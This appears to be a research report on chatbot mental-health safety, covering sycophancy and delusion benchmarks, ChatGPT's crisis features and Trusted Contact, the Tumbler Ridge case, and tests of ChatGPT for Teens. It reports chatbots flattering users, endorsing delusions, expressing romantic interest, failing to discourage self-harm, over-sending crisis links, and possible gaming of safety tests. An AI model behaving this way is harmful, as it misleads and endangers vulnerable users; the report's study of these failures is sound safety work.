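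| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms or praises the user | 64.3 | 88.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Attributes grand significance | 23.6 | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Endorses a delusion | 18.5 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 35.2 | 50.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
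| Discourages self-harm | 16.6 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's models have improved greatly where it matters most. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, compared with more than one in three for GPT-4o. Its average across the five behaviours that the researchers class as sycophantic was about 21%, roughly the same as for GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024. Even so, OpenAI seems to have done more than undo the harm that came with GPT-4o, because the kind of sycophancy has changed. GPT-5.4 made far fewer claims of grand significance than GPT-4 Turbo and more than twice as many "reflective summaries", in which a chatbot restates what the user has told it. Telling users that they have changed history seems much more dangerous than summarising their words.

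Google said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions almost as often as GPT-4o did. The researchers tested a preview version through a developer interface, and the consumer app may behave differently, so this doesn't prove Google's statement false. xAI's Grok 4.20 did worse than GPT-4o on three of the five behaviours in the table. It attributed grand significance, endorsed delusions and expressed romantic interest more often. It did better on the other two, praising users less and discouraging self-harm somewhat more.

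The researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary use. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the table doesn't measure the update that OpenAI withdrew. The judge's verdicts matched human labels 77.9% of the time, which is good enough to separate 1% from 37% but not to rank models a few points apart. The judge was an OpenAI model and may favour replies like its own. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

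Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 less safe. When the researchers added another 350 messages from the original conversation before the test, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of those replies may have been reasonable, since a chatbot need not repeat a warning in every message, but that doesn't explain the rise. The researchers found no clear effect of length on sycophancy itself once they accounted for the chatbot's earlier behavior in the conversation.

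The same study gives a reason not to rely on a sycophancy score alone. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest sycophancy of any model tested, at 9.9%, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies.

### Delusion and distress together

A chatbot might handle an ordinary crisis well and still fail someone whose distress is part of a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 invented users based on 40 reported cases. Another model played each user in 16-turn conversations that moved from small talk to distress and then to thoughts of self-harm or harming others. Each user appeared in two versions with the same level of distress, one with a delusional belief and one without. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

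GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated delusional content in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of its replies, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53% to 61%. The smaller models also offered less help. During the final, most dangerous phase, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, pointed the user towards support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one.

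These models detected the user's distress but still went along with the user's story. When the researchers told them to assess the distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion. In delusional conversations, offers of help were closely tied to how long a model had accepted the user's premises, and longer acceptance went with fewer offers. In the other conversations, longer acceptance went with slightly more offers.

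Prompts alone did not reliably fix this. Telling a model to assess distress made its replies less harmful in ordinary conversations, but the benefit disappeared when the user was deluded. Telling it to look for delusions and then plan its response worked better, but OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who had no delusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in DelusionEval, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9% of replies, probably because the two tests begin differently. Aquilina and colleagues let a model conduct the conversation from the start, so it can challenge a false belief early. Moore and colleagues give the model a conversation in which another chatbot has already agreed with the user many times. Anthropic used the same technique in the test on older conversations that Claude Opus 4.5 mostly failed. Both kinds of test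 are useful because a person may start a new conversation with a new model or use it to continue an old one.

The broadest test so far had similar results. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, too late for any of these three studies.

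All three concentrate on crises or delusions, but sycophancy can be much more ordinary. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, most of them written after GPT-5's launch. One user asked about a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT confirmed every suspicion and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided the conflict had been imaginary. The posts show that complaints continued, but they can't show how common the problem was, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to sycophancy.

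### Why companies still have a reason to flatter

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update because people who tried it liked it, and the company still has to please its users. GPT-5 came with a router, a system that chooses which model answers a message. OpenAI says it trains the router partly on which responses people prefer and when they switch models, so the router may favor agreeable answers, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can.

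OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction only partly addresses sycophancy. Someone who regrets a bad decision may eventually rate the chatbot lower. But someone who wrongly believes that ChatGPT has helped them make a historic discovery may be delighted with it for months, and OpenAI would record high satisfaction. To find this kind of harm, OpenAI needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as a clinician's judgement of the conversation.

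The return of GPT-4o also showed that users will protest when a company takes away a model they enjoy. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Altman saying in November 2026 that OpenAI would prioritise making its models "nice to work with". Altman was not promising flattery, and much of the criticism Mowshowitz describes concerned a model that misunderstood what people wanted. Still, OpenAI will be tempted to judge its success by whether users like the result.

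Users who defended GPT-4o had a reasonable point. A person in distress is more likely to keep talking to someone who is warm and takes their feelings seriously, and users who depended on GPT-4o lost it without warning. A chatbot can also be too quick to treat disagreement as illness. One Reddit user in Noshin and Sultana's study reported that ChatGPT repeatedly sent links to a crisis hotline during an argument over its factual errors.

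A 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Aquilina and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In Aquilina and colleagues' own simulations, models offered help less often when they repeatedly validated a user's emotions, whether or not the user was deluded.

But a chatbot can be kind to users without agreeing with their delusions. Aquilina and colleagues summarise the clinical guidance for psychosis, which is to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the false belief behind it. For example, a chatbot could tell a frightened user that being watched sounds terrifying, without agreeing that anyone is watching. GPT-5.5 came closest to this in their tests. It rarely validated delusions, and it scored 0.38 for dismissing users' emotions on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Human raters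 often disagreed about what counted as dismissive, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

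## Do crisis detection and Trusted Contact work as OpenAI said they would?

OpenAI has built most of the crisis safeguards it described in 2025, although Trusted Contact came late. In outside tests, its recent models respond fairly well when a user talks openly about a suicide plan and less reliably when the signs of danger are vague. Outsiders still can't tell how often the whole system connects someone in danger with another person.

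### From a user's message to human help

ChatGPT has to recognise that a user is in danger before most of its other safeguards can work. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to respond to talk of self-harm with empathy and to refuse to give instructions for it. Separate classifiers check the model's replies and block those that go against this training. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had let some harmful content through, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. It said it was adjusting the thresholds for blocking.

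When the system detects acute distress, it can move the conversation to another model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that its router would soon send some of these conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer on the context before answering. If the system misses the distress, the user stays with the original model.

ChatGPT also refers people who express suicidal intent to human help: the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI's August admission about long conversations was about these referrals. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. But when Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a later model, it still failed more often to discourage self-harm when they made the conversation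 longer.

A hotline number helps only if the user calls it, and a human reviewer has to look at the case before anyone else can step in. In August 2025, OpenAI said its reviewers handled cases where users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts or refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since added alerts for parents with linked accounts and for the contacts adults name through Trusted Contact. Adults who haven't named a contact can still get a hotline number, but Trusted Contact can't alert anyone for them.

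### The 120-day plan, item by item

The table scores each item in OpenAI's plan of 2 September 2025 by what the company had announced by 31 December, when the plan's 120 days ended. "Delivered" means that the feature or information appeared, whether or not it worked well.

| What OpenAI planned | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Link parents' and teenagers' accounts, with age-appropriate rules on by default | Delivered | Launched on 29 September |
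| Alert parents when a teenager is in acute distress | Delivered | Launched on 29 September, for linked accounts |
| Let parents switch off features, including memory and chat history | Partial | The launch list included memory but not chat history |
| Send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model | Partial | By 27 October OpenAI was sending them to "safer models" |
| Help people in more kinds of crisis | Delivered | A model update on 3 October covered psychosis, mania and emotional reliance |
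| Make emergency services and experts easier to reach | Partial | OpenAI expanded access to hotlines by 27 October; one-click emergency access is unconfirmed |
| Connect users with trusted contacts | Late | Launched on 7 May 2026 |
| Add clinicians, including specialists in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health | Unknown | The network appeared to grow, but OpenAI gave no figures for these specialties |
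| Say more about its expert advisers | Delivered | On 27 October OpenAI described the work of more than 170 clinicians |
| Report progress during the 120 days | Delivered | OpenAI published results on 27 October |

Two of these scores could reasonably be different. The "safer models" may well have been reasoning models, in which case OpenAI delivered the routing in full. The growth of the clinicians' network may partly come from counting psychologists as well as physicians. In September OpenAI had more than 250 physicians, and in October it had nearly 300 "physicians and psychologists". The following May it reported more than 260 physicians.

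OpenAI launched Trusted Contact 247 days after the plan, well past the intended period. On 27 February 2026, it was still promising to introduce the feature "soon". The plan's loose wording allowed for the delay. OpenAI also worked on the feature with clinicians and the American Psychological Association, and telling a relative about someone's suicidal crisis is delicate to automate. Even so, OpenAI could have said in its February update which parts of the plan were unfinished, but the update didn't mention the plan.

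The table leaves out ideas that OpenAI was only "exploring" in August 2025, such as letting teenagers choose an emergency contact with their parents' oversight. Only adults can use Trusted Contact, so it doesn't give teenagers that choice.

### How people find and use Trusted Contact

A user sets up Trusted Contact in ChatGPT's settings by naming one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. If they also see serious danger, the contact gets a short email, text or in-app message, according to OpenAI's launch post.

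The message mentions that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but leaves out what the user wrote. This privacy may make people more willing to enrol, but the contact has to work out how urgent the situation is. The feature also does nothing until the contact accepts, so someone who signs up during a crisis needs them to accept quickly.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) described an attempt to find the feature as an ordinary user would. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague then opened her first ChatGPT account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature, it replied that it saw no such feature and suggested she was thinking of another app. It corrected itself after she said she meant ChatGPT.

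The colleague had chosen a voice for ChatGPT during sign-up. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not available in voice mode and that the company was working on this. A spokesperson said that in typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone with suicidal thoughts. NPR tried only one new account, so its test can't show how many users OpenAI has told about the feature. The company has that information but said only that it had seen "good adoption".

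Low enrolment would limit the feature's value even if everything else worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 adults are in serious danger and 100 of them have a contact. The system flags 80 of those, reviewers approve 72 alerts, and 60 contacts read them in time, so the feature reaches 60 of the 1,000 people. Perfect detection would raise this to 75, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 120. NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT each week, so a small change in enrolment could affect many of them.

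Suicide-prevention experts told NPR that they saw some value in Trusted Contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, tried it and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Her organisation had held focus groups with people in its peer-support programmes, who wanted this kind of option, set up in advance while they were thinking clearly.

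Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that Trusted Contact would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She said that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and that a chatbot may not be able to overcome that belief. It also cannot replace a clinician who helps a patient decide whom to name. She still saw the feature as another opportunity for human connection.

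Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought OpenAI should ideally offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency. This would partly answer Lockman's concern, because a person could name a contact when opening an account, as patients do at a doctor's office, without first admitting to suicidal thoughts.

### Danger that builds up over time

A week after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI announced changes for conversations in which danger becomes clear only gradually. An ordinary question can mean something different if the user wrote an hour earlier about wanting to hurt someone. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect a request to earlier messages in the same conversation, and then either refuse it or calm the situation and guide the user to support.

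OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to connect warning signs across separate conversations. A model trained for this task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was researching how to carry this kind of caution from one chat to the next, and it followed up within nine months.

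In OpenAI's tests of the changes on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In its tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, but a success rate can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by half must have started at 67% or less. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate started at 50% or less. Either way, the earlier system failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these difficult conversations about suicide.

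That makes the 95% reliability figure from October 2025 less reassuring. OpenAI's chart of those results covers long conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions. A model could reliably refuse such requests and still miss danger that a user only hinted at.

OpenAI also checked the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the summaries don't seem to make ordinary conversations worse.

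### Independent tests of crisis response

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots in mid-2026. The researchers, who work at Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, invented six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and the other with an explicit plan. A language model played the user for 20 turns in each conversation. The researchers ran ten conversations for each version on each of eight chatbots, 960 in all.

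The researchers used the public products, so their results reflect any instructions and filters the companies add to the underlying models. GPT-5.4 then judged every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or acting as a substitute for professional care. The researchers paid particular attention to conversations with at least five instances of such behaviour.

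GPT-5.5 reached that level in 16.7% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.8%, Replika in 76.7% and Grok 4.3 in 82.5%. The three Character.AI characters tested ranged from 85.0% to 92.5%, and the worst was a "therapist".

The table gives the average number of harmful behaviours per conversation for five of the eight chatbots.

| Chatbot | Suicidal thoughts, no plan | Explicit plan |
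|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 became safer when the user had a suicide plan, while the other four models became more harmful. This is good evidence that OpenAI's crisis training works when the danger is obvious. GPT-5.5 did worse with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and 23.3% of those conversations contained five or more harmful behaviours.

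Detecting a crisis was not enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok detected the danger in 85.0% of conversations, yet it was among the most harmful products. The companion apps' responses were often attentive and nonjudgmental, but their crisis referral rate was only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots.

The judge, GPT-5.4, was an OpenAI model and may have favoured GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review did not check whether the judge applied them correctly. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users had a plan. The users also reflected life in Singapore, including its local form of English, which chatbots may handle differently from American English. Still, these problems do not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1.3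 and 21.2 harmful behaviours.

VERA-MH, a free test from the mental-health company Spring Health, examines in more detail how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented users, including ten at no risk to check for false alarms. A judge model assesses whether the chatbot detects possible danger, asks about it, guides the user to human care, responds supportively and stays within the limits of what an AI should do.

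Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier version in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulating 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on the five points. Of their 1,350 ratings, 23.9% were "high potential for harm" and 30.7% were "best practice".

The chatbots' most common serious failure was not checking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. By the automated judge's count, this happened in half of the conversations. In 23.3%, the chatbots fell short on offering mental-health resources and encouraging the user to turn to someone they trusted. A direct question can prompt a user to clarify a vague remark, which would make the later safeguards more likely to work. These figures combine results from OpenAI's and Google's models, and two of the three models are now old, so the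 figures don't measure how ChatGPT performs today.

The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main automated judge scored 0.81 against their consensus. But each of the four judge models that Bentley and colleagues tried missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. The simulated users also didn't closely match the degree of openness the researchers had intended, so the test may not adequately cover people who only hint at their thoughts.

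VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or anything a human reviewer does, so it can't test Trusted Contact. Spring Health also has a commercial interest in the results. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the company's own chatbot scored 82 out of 100, up from 76 after staff used the test to improve it, and that it did better than general chatbots. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that companies could game the test or pick their best results if nobody independent checks them. They put the cost of testing one company's chatbot at about $220, so an outside body could afford to do it often.

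A test by the company Mpathic supports the finding about vague danger. Fifty clinicians designed its 300 role-plays, and the six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

Tests of single messages can produce very different results from tests of longer conversations. *Introducing CARE*, from Rosebud, a company that makes a journaling app, reports that only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies to indirect signs of suicidal thinking. Liao and colleagues tested an earlier version of Grok, which may have been worse. But a chatbot can also give a good first reply and then go wrong over the next 19 turns, which a test of single messages would miss.

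### Tumbler Ridge

In the case of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI detected a dangerous user and did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small Canadian town killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported.

OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify referring her to the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

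The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the authorities released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company gave this account to the police.

OpenAI's decision was consistent with the policy it published in August 2025, under which it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. But a rule limited to imminent threats can easily exclude someone who is months away from an attack. Under a looser rule, though, the police may turn up at the homes of people who never meant to hurt anyone, and users may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect to be reported. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

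By the time of the letter, OpenAI no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider a referral, and mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the contact with the national police was in place.

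Altman apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user.

The public can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision without seeing what they read in June 2025, which hasn't been released. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general says the company has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). O'Leary's letter also promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, but it set no date and didn't specify what the company would publish.

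## Do ChatGPT's protections for teenagers work as advertised?

Some of the protections work as advertised. In a large outside test in 2026, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play with teenagers and generally kept dangerous information from them. It was less reliable at directing a teenager in crisis to professional help, and it sent very few alerts to parents. OpenAI says the testers didn't give the alerts time to start working, which probably explains some of the missing alerts but maybe not all of them.

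### What OpenAI offers teenagers and their parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. It is not a separate app or model.

Parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Either can also end the link at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. A parent can't read the teenager's conversations but can turn off features such as voice and block ChatGPT during "Quiet Hours". The parent can also set "Study Hours", during which new chats open in a mode that guides students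 through a problem instead of solving it.

Linking also turns on parental alerts. As with Trusted Contact, trained reviewers check conversations that an automated system has flagged. If they find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification that names the type of concern but leaves out what the teenager wrote. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the message that raised the concern. The eating-disorder alerts were added later, on 10 September. OpenAI had said at the August launch that they would come within weeks, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported.

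Teenagers without a linked parent get no such alerts. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that most parents never use tools like these, partly because companies make them hard to find.

Age prediction is meant to catch teenagers who sign up as adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the account's age, the times of day the person is active, usage patterns and the age they gave to estimate whether they are under 18. The general topics a user discusses may also count, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the model classifies an adult account as probably belonging to a minor, OpenAI moves it to the teenage version and emails the user.

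When the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses some features until they prove their age, usually with a selfie or an identity document. A teenager it mistakes for an adult gets none of the protections. OpenAI said in January that it would default to the safer version when unsure of a user's age. But Robbie Torney of the non-profit Common Sense Media told Engadget that when ChatGPT for Teens launched, OpenAI had not published how often either mistake happens.

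The under-18 rules that OpenAI revised for the August launch limit romance and emotional dependence. They also forbid first-person violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic, and instruct the model to take extra care not to present itself as the user's friend.

### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the test and published the results on 7 October as *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute is the research arm of Common Sense Media, which rates apps and films for families and campaigns for children's safety online. The researchers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch (13 July to 17 August) and half after it (25 August to 28 September). They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both rounds.

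The most important prompts were 390 messages about mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists identified the 201 that warranted a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing ChatGPT's answers. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the user to a specific kind of professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult.

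The Youth AI Safety Institute wanted ChatGPT to succeed at least 95% of the time in handling the most severe dangers, which it calls "Red Lines". *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the institute doesn't expect perfection, but because a missed crisis can be fatal, it would rather a chatbot offered help too often than too seldom.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

The table shows the percentage of replies to the 201 crisis prompts that contained each kind of help.

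| The reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| A referral to a specific professional | 68 | 58 |
| A general medical resource | 46 | 37 |
| Any of these three | 77 | 74 |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88 | 78 |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13 |

The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. That figure comes from the 26% of replies after the launch that offered none of the first three kinds of help, and it doesn't count advice to talk to a trusted adult. Since 94% of replies gave that advice, at most 6% suggested neither a trusted adult nor a resource, compared with at most 13% before the launch. On this broader measure, ChatGPT may have improved.

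A hotline still matters because a teenager may be afraid of the adults at home, or may have decided not to tell anyone they know. The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six replies and could be chance, but about 20 fewer replies included a hotline. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, although the share of suicide and self-harm replies with any of the three resources stayed at 88%. For substance use, the share with a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

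ChatGPT missed the 95% standard on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. No reply about eating disorders named a hotline in either round. But ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts, none of which warranted one. Teenagers who often see unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

The most worrying change may be that ChatGPT asks users fewer questions. Before the launch, it often asked whether a user felt faint or was having trouble breathing. Afterwards it rarely asked anything, even when a tester described an injury or a friend who had said goodbye and stopped answering. Bentley and colleagues had already found that the most common serious failure in older models was not checking on a user's safety.

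ChatGPT's replies also became about half as long but harder to read, partly because of medical terms. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade in American schools. A frightened 13-year-old may not understand a reply saying that a symptom "needs prompt in-person assessment".

The clinicians judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound and some of it better than before the launch. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide her behaviour from her mother, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to see a doctor.

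### Friendship, role-play and time limits

ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds of testing, but indirect approaches worked better. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as if it were the tester's partner. It also agreed to role-play a father and daughter caught in a shooting at a carnival, and said it would keep the violence non-graphic. OpenAI's new rules forbid such role-play whether or not the violence is graphic.

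The launch did little to make ChatGPT sound less like a friend. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was "probably deep blue". When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same answer it had given before the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute also objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me", but a distressed teenager may need some warmth to keep talking. The reply about talking too much is harder to defend because it reassured a user who had just raised a possible problem.

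Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who didn't take part in the research, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that humanlike language and styles of interaction are not acceptable for children, and probably not for adults.

During one conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT prompted the tester to choose between two versions of its reply. OpenAI uses these choices to learn what people like. The preferences of someone in a psychotic crisis are a poor guide to what helps them, and the prompt interrupted a conversation that needed care.

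OpenAI had also promised reminders to take a break. Testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch and saw two reminders, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. Quiet Hours did shut ChatGPT down, but a teenager could get around them by changing the time zone on their device.

Leaving Study Hours was even easier, because a teenager only had to delete "@study" from the start of a message. OpenAI said this was intentional because it wanted a flexible tool rather than a lock, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI hasn't broken a promise, since according to its help page Study Hours don't restrict access to ChatGPT. But a parent who sees only the name might expect more restriction.

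### The dispute over parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested what triggers an alert by creating more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linking each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers, aged 13 to 17, in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Each included an explicit disclosure, but no parent's account received an alert.

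The main set of crisis prompts produced only four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks and received two alerts, which came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account and received two more, both within an hour of testing on the topic. The researchers concluded from this that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is.

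OpenAI gave the researchers a different explanation, saying that alerts can't go out until two accounts have been linked for about three hours. A spokesperson said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that the company uses this time to check identities so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour after that.

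OpenAI also said that most of the testing may have finished before "activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI's other statements make clear that it meant the delay after linking each account. Tech Times UK took it to mean that the tests came before the controls had fully launched, but parental controls had been available for a year.

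The researchers then checked their accounts. Some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told NPR that several accounts had passed the initial period and still produced no alerts.

The alerts don't start working as soon as a parent links accounts, and OpenAI hadn't told parents about the delay. Its help page didn't mention it on 1 August, and the company added this information after the researchers shared their findings. A parent who linked accounts because a child was already in crisis could easily have assumed the alerts were working straight away.

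The delay probably explains the results for accounts linked for less than three hours. It doesn't explain the results for the other accounts so easily, but the Youth AI Safety Institute didn't publish how many of those accounts there were, which teenagers they represented, or whether the three hours had passed before the conversations began. OpenAI has records that could show whether its system flagged those conversations and what the reviewers decided. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell how often alerts fail on accounts that have finished linking.

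The evidence for the researchers' theory about account history is also weak. They date the second round's suicide and self-harm alert to 28 August, three days after that round began. Unless they had used the account before that round, it had only a few days of history, not weeks. OpenAI's explanation fits that alert at least as well. The accounts that produced alerts also differed from the new ones in other ways, including how many messages the testers had sent.

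Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, which OpenAI didn't start sending alerts about until 10 September. The researchers didn't date these conversations, so some may have taken place before an alert was possible. Another teenager lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if he found out. A reviewer might reasonably have hesitated to alert him, though the girl clearly needed help from someone.

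The alerts seem to have become faster. Torney told Engadget that when Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took from 24 to more than 48 hours, and some never came. The two alerts after the August launch met OpenAI's one-hour target, but two are far too few to show that OpenAI usually meets it.

The testers received two alerts for 450 prompts, but that doesn't show that OpenAI missed hundreds of emergencies. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but a message can call for a hotline number without justifying a warning to a parent, and one alert might reasonably cover several messages. Still, the testers kept discussing the same dangers and received no second alert. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was recent.

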